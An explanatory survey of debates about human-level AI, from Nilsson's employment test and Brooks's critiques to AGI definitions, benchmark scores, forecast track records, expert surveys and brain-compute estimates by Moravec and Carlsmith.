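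Nils Nilsson, who had helped build the robot Shakey, argued in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005) that real human-level AI would be able to do most of the jobs that people do for pay. He proposed an "employment test" that would measure progress by the fraction of those jobs machines could do acceptably. He wanted one system with modest built-in abilities that people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than a separate program for each, which might raise the fraction without producing anything general.

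These complaints make little sense if everyone was already working toward human-level intelligence. Brooks is right about what the founders wanted, and probably right that many later researchers hoped their narrow work would contribute to that goal. But hoping to contribute to it is different from having a research program aimed at it. Much of the million person-years he counted went into improving speech recognition, scheduling or factory vision, which would have been worth doing even if nobody had wanted an artificial mind.

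This weakens his argument but doesn't refute it. If only one person-year in ten went toward general intelligence, that would still be 100,000 person-years, more than thirty times what Turing thought the job would take. Researchers also turned to blocks, expert rules and separate specialties partly because their more general programs kept failing, so the shortage of direct attempts is some evidence that the goal was hard.

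### The name "AGI" and Brooks's objection to it

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about future weapons. The phrase caught on after Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel in the early 2000s as a book title. Goertzel and his colleagues wanted a name for work on AI's original goal, which had become embarrassing. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building thinking machines was treated as "a nutcase."

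In 2018, Brooks looked at what groups using the new name, AGI, had produced, to show journalists that the name did not mean new progress. The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* had published 47 papers in ten years, none about a working system with meaningful intelligence. One research institute near San Francisco had produced 93 papers, talks and reports since 2001, 36 of which predicted when AGI would arrive. Brooks told journalists not to come back in ten years and ask where the promised AGI was.

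A reader pointed out that Brooks had left out some much larger groups that used the name AGI. Demis Hassabis used it for his research at DeepMind, which he had founded with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. OpenAI described its mission as building safe AGI. Brooks was right that the goal was as old as the field, but he judged the revival by its smallest groups. The companies he left out were about to put far more money and computing power into general systems than anyone had before.

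### Chess, the Turing test and moving goalposts

People who think AI has already succeeded often complain that whenever a machine passes a test of intelligence, skeptics decide the test never required intelligence. The mathematician Claude Shannon, who later co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, anticipated this in 1950, when he wrote that a skillful chess program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to restrict what they meant by "thinking."

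Many researchers expected chess to reveal something about intelligence. Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor." In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might refuse to play because it would rather talk about poetry.

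But Deep Blue, the 1997 winner, ran its search on chips made for chess and scored positions with rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters. It could not play checkers. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, when an earlier version won one game against Kasparov. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realized that it did not. McCarthy was disappointed in the researchers. They had long called chess the fruit fly of AI, and he complained in 1997 that they had behaved like geneticists who bred fruit flies for racing.

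Hofstadter moved his goalpost for a good reason. He had expected a machine that played chess well to have other abilities too, but chess programs had none. Psychologists have long known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and they call the factor behind this pattern *g*, for general intelligence. Skill at chess is therefore some evidence of a person's other abilities, but machines need not follow the same pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) traces a similar dispute over language models, in which the AI researcher François Chollet has argued that enough training data can produce skill at a test without any general ability to reason.

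Turing expected that by about 2000 an average interrogator in his test would have no more than a 70 percent chance of picking out the person after five minutes. (Brooks mistakenly reversed this, giving the machine a 70 percent chance of fooling people.) Turing also expected that educated people would by then speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But weak programs did fairly well at short conversations. In 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its poor English and its ignorance.

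In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran Turing's version of the test, in which interrogators question a hidden person and a hidden machine and decide which is human. The interrogators were students and paid online volunteers. After five minutes, they took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. The researchers had told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang. Without that character, interrogators chose it 36 percent of the time, so they were right in 64 percent of cases, which was still low enough to meet Turing's standard.

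Jones and Bergen also included ELIZA, a 1966 program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions. Interrogators chose it over a real person 23 percent of the time. They were therefore right 77 percent of the time, and ELIZA would have met Turing's standard if that figure had been 70 percent or lower. A five-minute test cannot show much about intelligence if a program this simple almost passes it.

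Some skeptics had rejected the Turing test well before LLMs passed it. Brooks wrote in 2018 that "stupid chat bots" had done well at it, and proposed his care robot and ward planner as replacements. The charge of moving the goalposts doesn't apply to people who said beforehand that a test was too weak, though it is fairer against anyone who accepted the test until a machine passed it.

The poor-proxy defense is also weaker for LLMs than it was for Deep Blue, because a model that can pass for a person in conversation can also write programs, translate, summarize contracts and solve physics problems. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that LLMs have this range because predicting text requires a lot of knowledge about the world. He dates the arrival of AGI to the first systems that mastered language, since people could then ask them to do almost anything, even if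 the results were poor. He treats generality as separate from level of performance, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the early LLMs general even though they were barely articulate. Someone whose goal was always a general system that performs as well as people do can accept all of this and still deny that those models had reached it.

Each side now accuses the other of changing the definition. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the consultancy Forrester, criticizes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus for helping to write one definition and then arguing from a bet with ten requirements, several of which look more like superintelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, argues that enthusiasts have weakened a term that originally meant robust competence across a wide range of environments,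 including unfamiliar ones.

They cite a 2007 definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which shows what that original meaning would require. Legg and Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ, V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments therefore count for more, but every environment counts for something. No computer can calculate K in general, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. The formula also has no human level in it. People would have some score, which nobody knows, and a machine could be very intelligent by this measure while being bad at the particular things people do. It is an odd standard for deciding whether AI has caught up with humans.

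### Current definitions and the scores they give

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is close to Nilsson's employment test, but stricter in one respect, because machines must do the work better than people, not just acceptably. The definition would be hard to satisfy without robots, since people earn money from physical work such as nursing, cooking and building. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and what societies choose to reward. OpenAI has also used a much vaguer definition, in *Our vision for the future of AGI*: "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans."

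Researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They left out physical tasks but included metacognitive ones, such as planning and judging one's own work. An "emerging" AGI is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult at most of the tasks, an "expert" one matches the 90th percentile, and the top level outperforms everyone. The comparison with skilled adults matters because a system that knows more law than most people might still be worse than most lawyers. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, even the paper's 2025 update rated existing systems as only "emerging."

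In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues used a well-educated adult as their standard. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a total score of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
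| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. The total score does not measure how much of the work remains, because it gives ten abilities equal weight however hard they are to achieve. The scores for individual abilities are more informative. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, so the famous theorems that AI systems have proved since then would add no points. Both GPT-5 and the earlier model tested scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which would limit a system with full marks for everything else to 90 out of 100. More compute and better training had raised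 several scores by six or seven points in about two years but did not raise this one, as people who think AI research is missing an idea would expect. However, two models are a small sample, and neither was designed to keep learning after release.

### The claim that AI is already there

In February 2026 *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, of the University of California San Diego, arguing that LLMs already have human-level intelligence. They defined general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Johnson explains, they sorted the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation, the next is expert performance such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that LLMs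 had reached the first two, and thought it unfair to demand the third of machines because almost no humans reach it. They also argued that a machine doesn't have to be free of errors or work the way a brain does. Nor did they think it needs a body, since nobody thought Stephen Hawking less intelligent for communicating almost entirely through text and synthesized speech.

Several replies were about what goes on inside the machine. In a reply under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that a big enough table listing a good answer to every possible question would pass any typed test without being intelligent. In his view, good answers are evidence of intelligence in people because we know that other people produce them in roughly the way we do. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argued that statistical text prediction is enough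 to explain what LLMs do, so we don't need to attribute intelligence to them as well. By that standard, a machine whose builders understood it completely could never be intelligent, whatever it did. These are serious objections to saying that LLMs think or understand. They matter much less to whether machines can do what people can do, which is the question Brooks raised with his two jobs.

The objections about ability are more damaging. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that companies train models for the benchmarks, and that models that score well often fail when conditions change slightly. They also say that LLMs lack persistent goals, struggle with long tasks, and depend on people to set up and check their work. Parts of their argument were soon out of date. They described the models' mathematics as fast recombination of existing techniques, on problems that were sometimes merely obscure.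 That description is hard to apply to the theorems AI systems proved later in 2026. Their economic evidence included studies of automation from 2023, before AI systems could work alone for hours.

Chen and his colleagues are weakest on learning. They answered the objection that LLMs need vastly more examples than children do by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard is as good as one who took one year. That is true only while the game stays the same, and many jobs change far more than chess does. Another commenter at Daily Nous, Daniel Story, noticed that they defined general intelligence by what humans can do and then called it biased to expect the human ability to control a body. They could have avoided this inconsistency by limiting their claim to work done through a screen, where their evidence is strong.

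When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left others to decide whether the model qualified. He ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that AGI had arrived. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose reasoning test Brockman had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

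Goertzel told Musser that Astra did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. But if the goal is to match people, doing a researcher's work faster than the researcher should count in the machine's favor.

Hassabis sets a much harder standard for AGI. 程 (2026) reported in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis thinks AGI is still two or three years away and has proposed an "Einstein test" for it. Developers would give a system only the scientific knowledge that existed before 1901 and see whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity. Chen and his colleagues would place this test in their highest tier, and nearly everyone alive would fail it. The scientific literature of 1900 is also tiny compared with what LLMs normally train on, so a system might fail because it lacked originality or simply because it had too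 little text to learn from.

OpenAI now puts less weight on the term AGI. Its 2018 charter mentions AGI twelve times, while *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) mentions it twice. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, has called it an "irrelevant marketing term." An earlier agreement with Microsoft had made reaching AGI a contractual trigger, but Brockman said at the Astra briefing that this was no longer so. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). In the charter, OpenAI had also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first and start helping it. The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which nobody can estimate without first agreeing on what counts as success.

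## How forecasts of human-level AI have fared, and what experts now expect

Any forecast of when machines will match people depends on how hard the forecaster thinks that is. AI forecasters have missed badly in both directions. Their predictions were too early in the 1950s and 1960s and, on many measures, too late in the past two years. If most had missed in the same direction, later forecasters could adjust for the error.

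### Forecasts from 1957 to 1967

Simon made four predictions about the next ten years in a November 1957 talk, which he and Newell published in 1958. A computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition." A computer would also "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem," and would write music in which critics found "considerable aesthetic value." The fourth prediction was that "most theories in psychology" would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

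Ten years later none of this had happened. In 1967 the program Mac Hack became the first to beat a person in a chess tournament, but it played like a modest amateur. The next year the Scottish chess master David Levy bet McCarthy and Michie that no program would beat him in a match within ten years, and he won the bet. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, forty years after Simon's talk.

The predicted theorem took about as long. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors are enough for any map, but they had worked out the strategy themselves. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP itself proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for about sixty years. By then David Cope's software was composing imitations of Bach that some listeners mistook for Bach's own work. Psychologists came to describe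 the mind as processing information, but most of them never wrote their theories as programs.

Simon went further in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), writing that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." In *Computation: Finite and Infinite Machines* (1967), Minsky expected that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved and few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside "the machine's realm." Simon's deadline passed in 1985, when companies were buying expert systems that each handled one specialty, and Minsky's passed in the 1990s.

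Machines eventually won at chess and proved new theorems, so Simon and Newell's error there was mostly about timing. The forecast of "any work a man can do" failed differently, because machines that could play championship chess turned out to be no closer to nursing or plumbing.

### Ninety-five predictions

People remember these forecasts partly because they were so bold, which makes them a poor sample of what researchers expected. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a larger sample in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012). They found 95 forecasts that gave a date for human-level AI in a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, dating from 1950 to 2012. They reduced each forecast to the year by which the forecaster seemed to think human-level AI was more likely than not, and recorded whether the forecaster was an expert.

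More than a third of the forecasters had put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found no sign that they do. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, and recent forecasts looked much like those that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala were not surprised that experts did no better. People become good at judging things when they face similar cases repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do, but nobody gets such practice in predicting human-level AI.

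A forecaster who considered only how long AI research had gone without reaching human-level intelligence would have predicted a longer wait each year, rather than repeatedly saying twenty years. Under Laplace's rule, the wait for even odds of success is one year longer than the time already spent trying. Counting from 1956, that wait would have been 11 years in 1966 and 57 years in 2012. People who still said twenty years in 2012 must have either thought that the field's progress made up for its failures or not considered the failures at all.

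But nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every predicted date that had passed was too early, and the study could not show that any forecast was too late.

### Mitchell's four fallacies

In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that researchers predicted such early dates for human-level AI because they kept making four mistakes.

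One mistake Mitchell described is treating success at a narrow task as a step toward general intelligence, as many people did when Deep Blue won at chess. She cited the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the Moon. LLMs complicate her argument because the narrow task of predicting text gave them a wide range of abilities. In 2021 nobody had a reliable way to tell which narrow tasks would lead to such broad abilities.

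Researchers also assume that the same tasks will be easy or hard for machines as for people. After DeepMind described Go as one of the most challenging games for AI, Gary Marcus pointed out that charades would be much harder for a machine, though any child can play it. Mitchell's criticism of this assumption has held up best of her four points, since AI mastered research mathematics before housework.

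Her third complaint was about the names researchers give to programs and tests. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had warned in 1976 that a programmer who calls a routine "UNDERSTAND" may start to believe that it understands. Mitchell's modern example was a Stanford question-answering test in which programs only have to pick out the right phrase from an accompanying passage. When programs outscored people on it, news outlets ran headlines claiming that machines now read better than humans.

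The last fallacy is that intelligence is all in the brain, so a big enough computer could have it without a body or emotions. Mitchell quoted Hinton, who had said that the largest networks had billions of connections while the brain has trillions, and that hardware engineers would close the gap. She was more cautious about her own view in a later interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, calling herself agnostic about whether intelligence needs a body, though she thought having one makes learning more efficient. She still doubted that LLMs had the models of the world, or the ability to make analogies, that people use to deal with new situations.

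All four mistakes make people expect AI too soon. They are no help in explaining why anyone would expect it too late.

### The opposite error

Todd, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by somewhat less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and he thought readers would have done well to take their "six months" to mean six to eighteen.

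| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% solved by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming contest for AI | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person takes | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
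| Share of work tasks that people do with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for AI on the mathematics and programming tests were higher than most people's, so the typical forecast was even further off than his. The largest miss was on famous open problems. In December 2024 more than a thousand researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. A similar group surveyed in 2023 had said 27 years, or 2050, according to VentureBeat, so the expected date had not moved closer between the surveys. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked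 solution to one of the seven problems, which its AI agents had found.

Todd gave two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one in case the faster pace did not last. He had also misjudged the shape of the curve. When scores are low and double in each period, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. Someone who thinks in percentage points would see a two-point gain and expect a model at 10 percent to reach only 12.

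His comparison covers a short period, and its results are not independent, since anyone who missed the speedup after 2024 would be too low on nearly every line of the table. Most of the lines also concern test scores or sales, which can rise quickly even when no machine is close to doing everything people do. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now.

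Other people's selections give a different impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public claims. Four of the five it had settled by September 2026 had missed. The misses included Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Amodei's forecast that AI would soon write 90 percent of code. The one that came true was a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Five is a very small sample, and the claims were chosen for prominence. Allowing for Todd's "six to eighteen months" would also make some of the misses near misses, though hardly the one about radiologists.

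A much more detailed forecast came from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described a rapid rise to superhuman AI. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that the measurable parts of the scenario were happening at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75 percent. Revenue, however, grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted. According to Todd, the scenario had the largest AI company reaching annualized revenue of $38 billion by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

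### How Brooks's predictions have done

On January 1, 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. He gave the dates as "NET" (no earlier than) a year, "BY" a year, or "NIML" ("not in my lifetime"), which he takes to mean not before 2050. As the years pass, he marks each date as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that he had done pretty well but had been a little too optimistic overall.

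Brooks's most successful AI prediction was that people would agree on a "next big thing" between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already written the paper behind it. LLMs fit both parts. ChatGPT made them famous at the end of 2022, and Google's researchers had published the transformer paper in June 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be LLMs and that he was lucky with the year.

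He predicted something "beyond deep learning," though, and LLMs are deep networks with far more data and compute. He was right about when a new wave would come, but it came from the method he expected the field to move past. He also predicted that by 2020 the popular press would be running stories that the era of deep learning was over. Journalists did write about its limits, but OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and deep learning has dominated AI since.

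Brooks came close with another AI prediction. He predicted a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not fall into recognizable patterns. He expected laboratory demonstrations no earlier than 2023 and working products in 2025. By 2025 several chatbots could draw on earlier conversations, but their prose probably still fell into recognizable patterns.

*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* lists 14 of Brooks's predictions about AI and robotics, most of which are hard to get wrong. Only five include a "BY" date, and one of those, academic rumblings about the limits of deep learning by 2017, was already about the past when he published it. A "no earlier than" date fails only if the event comes early, so someone who gave "no earlier than 2100" for every hard problem would also have a good record so far. For example, Brooks predicted that investors would realize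 no earlier than 2021 that they needed something more than "X + Deep Learning." Investors have since put enormous sums into deep learning, but the prediction has not failed, because they did not reach that conclusion before 2021.

Forecasts that give probabilities are easier to score. A standard penalty, the Brier score, is (p − x)², where p is the forecast probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving a problem like the Millennium ones by December 2027, so his penalty is (0.07 − 1)², or about 0.86. Someone with no opinion who said 50 percent would have received a penalty of 0.25. Brooks gave dates without probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much a miss should count against him.

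In January 2025 Brooks added another verdict, "hemming and hawing," for things that seem to have happened but are not what people were promised. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis, which still get help from remote staff. He had predicted that no American city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose any pickup and drop-off points before 2032. That date was too pessimistic if Waymo counts; otherwise the prediction still stands. Brooks has a fair case, since he meant cars that need no human help. But he added the label after the event, and it can only help predictions that something would take a long time. To his credit, he relaxed the definition for another prediction, that fifty big cities would not have such taxis before 2028, and still expects to be right.

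The list contains nothing about mathematics, programming or office work. In his essays of the same year, Brooks listed writing and debugging programs among the abilities AI lacked, but he didn't predict when AI would gain it. His scorecard is therefore little help in judging the areas where AI has improved most since 2018. Several of its predictions would test his deeper views. He expects no AI system before 2030 to have an ongoing existence like a mouse's, in which no day repeats another. He expects no robot as attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, and he doesn't expect to live to see one that understands people as a six-year-old does. He has also predicted that researchers will explore several alternatives to today's artificial neurons in the decade to 2036 without producing a clear winner.

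### What experts say when someone asks them

Surveys avoid the bias toward bold public statements, because researchers who would never publish a forecast will often answer a questionnaire. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) conducted the largest, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and received answers in 2023 from 2,778 people with papers at leading AI venues. They asked some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence," which AI Impacts, the project that runs the survey, defines as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked others about "full automation of labor," the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation.

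The researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. The 69-year gap between such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled view of how far away human-level AI was. Respondents were also asked in different ways, either for the year by which the chance would reach 50 percent or for the chance by a particular year, and the second form tends to produce later dates.

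The published dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then merge the curves. Suppose, in an extreme case, that 51 of 100 respondents are certain human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and the other 49 are certain it will arrive in 2105. The average probability passes 50 percent in 2035. If two of the 51 switch to 2105, it does not pass 50 percent until 2105. A large change in the published date may therefore reflect a small change in opinion.

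That is a reason to be careful with the most quoted result of the series. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reported that the date at which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI had moved only from 2061 to 2059 since 2016. In the survey a year later, that date was 13 years earlier than in 2022. ChatGPT had come out between the two surveys, and it probably impressed researchers as much as everyone else.

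| Who answered | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 AI researchers, 2023 | When AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| The same survey | When machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 |
| 475 people, mostly academics, for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 2025 | Whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
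| Experts and superforecasters on a Forecasting Research Institute panel, April and May 2026 | When AI would beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if it does so this century | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters |
| 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff, August 2026 | Whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults and 91% of staff said yes |

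In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported forecasts for a narrower goal than the one Grace and colleagues used. It excluded physical work but still required AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals. The respondents had also seen nearly three more years of progress, but their dates were still close to 2047. Their true expectation is somewhat later, because the question told them to assume that AI would reach the goal this century.

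*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, compared the company's staff with the public. Over half of the staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of American workers. Both groups could be right, since a programmer's job may be much easier to automate than a nurse's. But different jobs cannot explain why the groups disagree on the Nobel question, which is the same for everyone. According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. Staff may expect more because they see models before the public does, or because people who expect rapid progress choose to work at such a company and profit if it happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting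 methods, warns that AI researchers in general may be self-selected in the same way.

Of these surveys, only the AAAI panel's included a direct question about whether scale would be enough, and about three quarters of the respondents doubted it. Their view deserves some weight, since they know the methods and many of them have watched earlier ones stall. But people from much the same community had just predicted that AI would solve a Millennium problem about thirty years later than it did. It is also unclear what the survey's respondents counted as "current approaches." Someone thinking only of larger pre-training runs could reasonably have said no in 2025 while expecting a great deal from reinforcement learning. Todd had predicted that larger pre-training runs, reinforcement learning, giving models more computing time to answer, and software that lets them act as agents would all keep working,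 and so far they have.

A forecast date is even less informative about whether an idea is missing. One researcher may answer 2047 because they expect the chips and power stations to take that long to build, and another because they expect an unknown principle to take twenty years to find. Patel argued in 2025 that LLMs' inability to learn on the job would hold them back for years. Mowshowitz reported in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) that by November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. The new date alone doesn't show whether Patel had stopped thinking that continual learning needed a new idea or now thought that somebody would find one soon.

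AI systems might also find the missing ideas themselves. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They drew on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was already making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. METR thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was plausible, and earlier forecasts by the AI Futures Project have been too early. If this one is right, though, Brooks could be right that many ideas are missing but wrong about the hundreds of years, because he based that guess on how long people take to find them.

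## Theoretical estimates of how hard the problem is

Forecasts of human-level AI differ widely, partly because there is no agreed measure of how much work is left. Several researchers have tried to estimate the difficulty from the size of the human brain, the history of evolution, the mathematics of learning, and the nervous systems of worms and flies.

### The computing power of a brain

Moravec, who had compared a mainframe with human vision in 1976, extended the comparison to the whole brain in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because it detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. It does this at about a million points of an image, ten times a second. A program needs roughly 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a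 billion, instructions a second (1,000 MIPS, or millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine one chess position, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. To match it at chess, an ordinary computer would need to run at about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue as support for the estimate. But nobody has measured what share of his brainpower Kasparov used, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as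 plausible.

Moravec used the estimate to explain AI's slow start. By his account, the computing power available to a typical AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, a hundred-millionth of his estimate for the brain. Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful over the same period, but AI researchers lost access to the largest machines as funding shrank, and later, as Brooks also noted, they bought more computers rather than faster ones. After 1990 the power available to a program rose quickly, to about 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read print, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. EQP, the program that proved the Robbins conjecture, ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have needed almost five years at 1 MIPS.

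The economist Robin Hanson doubted that hardware mattered as much as Moravec believed. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he pointed out that progress had followed computer speed in chess, speech recognition and handwriting recognition. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had avoided these problems because they knew they needed fast machines, and had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. He also asked whether a funder who believed Moravec should fire most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

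Moravec gave the example of 1,000 researchers whose computers double in power every year. Their machines would be fast enough for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have fast enough machines in year 14, but Moravec did not think ten people could do enough trial and error by then. He thereby conceded that computing power, though necessary, is not sufficient.

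In the same set of comments, the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg questioned whether the retina was a fair sample of the brain, since it is flat and highly specialized. Scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume would make Moravec's estimate 10 to 100 times lower, though Sandberg mistakenly wrote that it would be higher. When he counted the signals passing between clusters of cells in the cortex, he got a figure 100 times higher than Moravec's. Moravec defended volume as the better guide, but he called his method "a risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000).

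Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy who consulted more than thirty experts, made a more thorough estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He gave most weight to a method that counts signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on a signal once every one to ten seconds. If a computer needs 1 to 100 operations to imitate each signal's effect, imitating the whole brain would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough.

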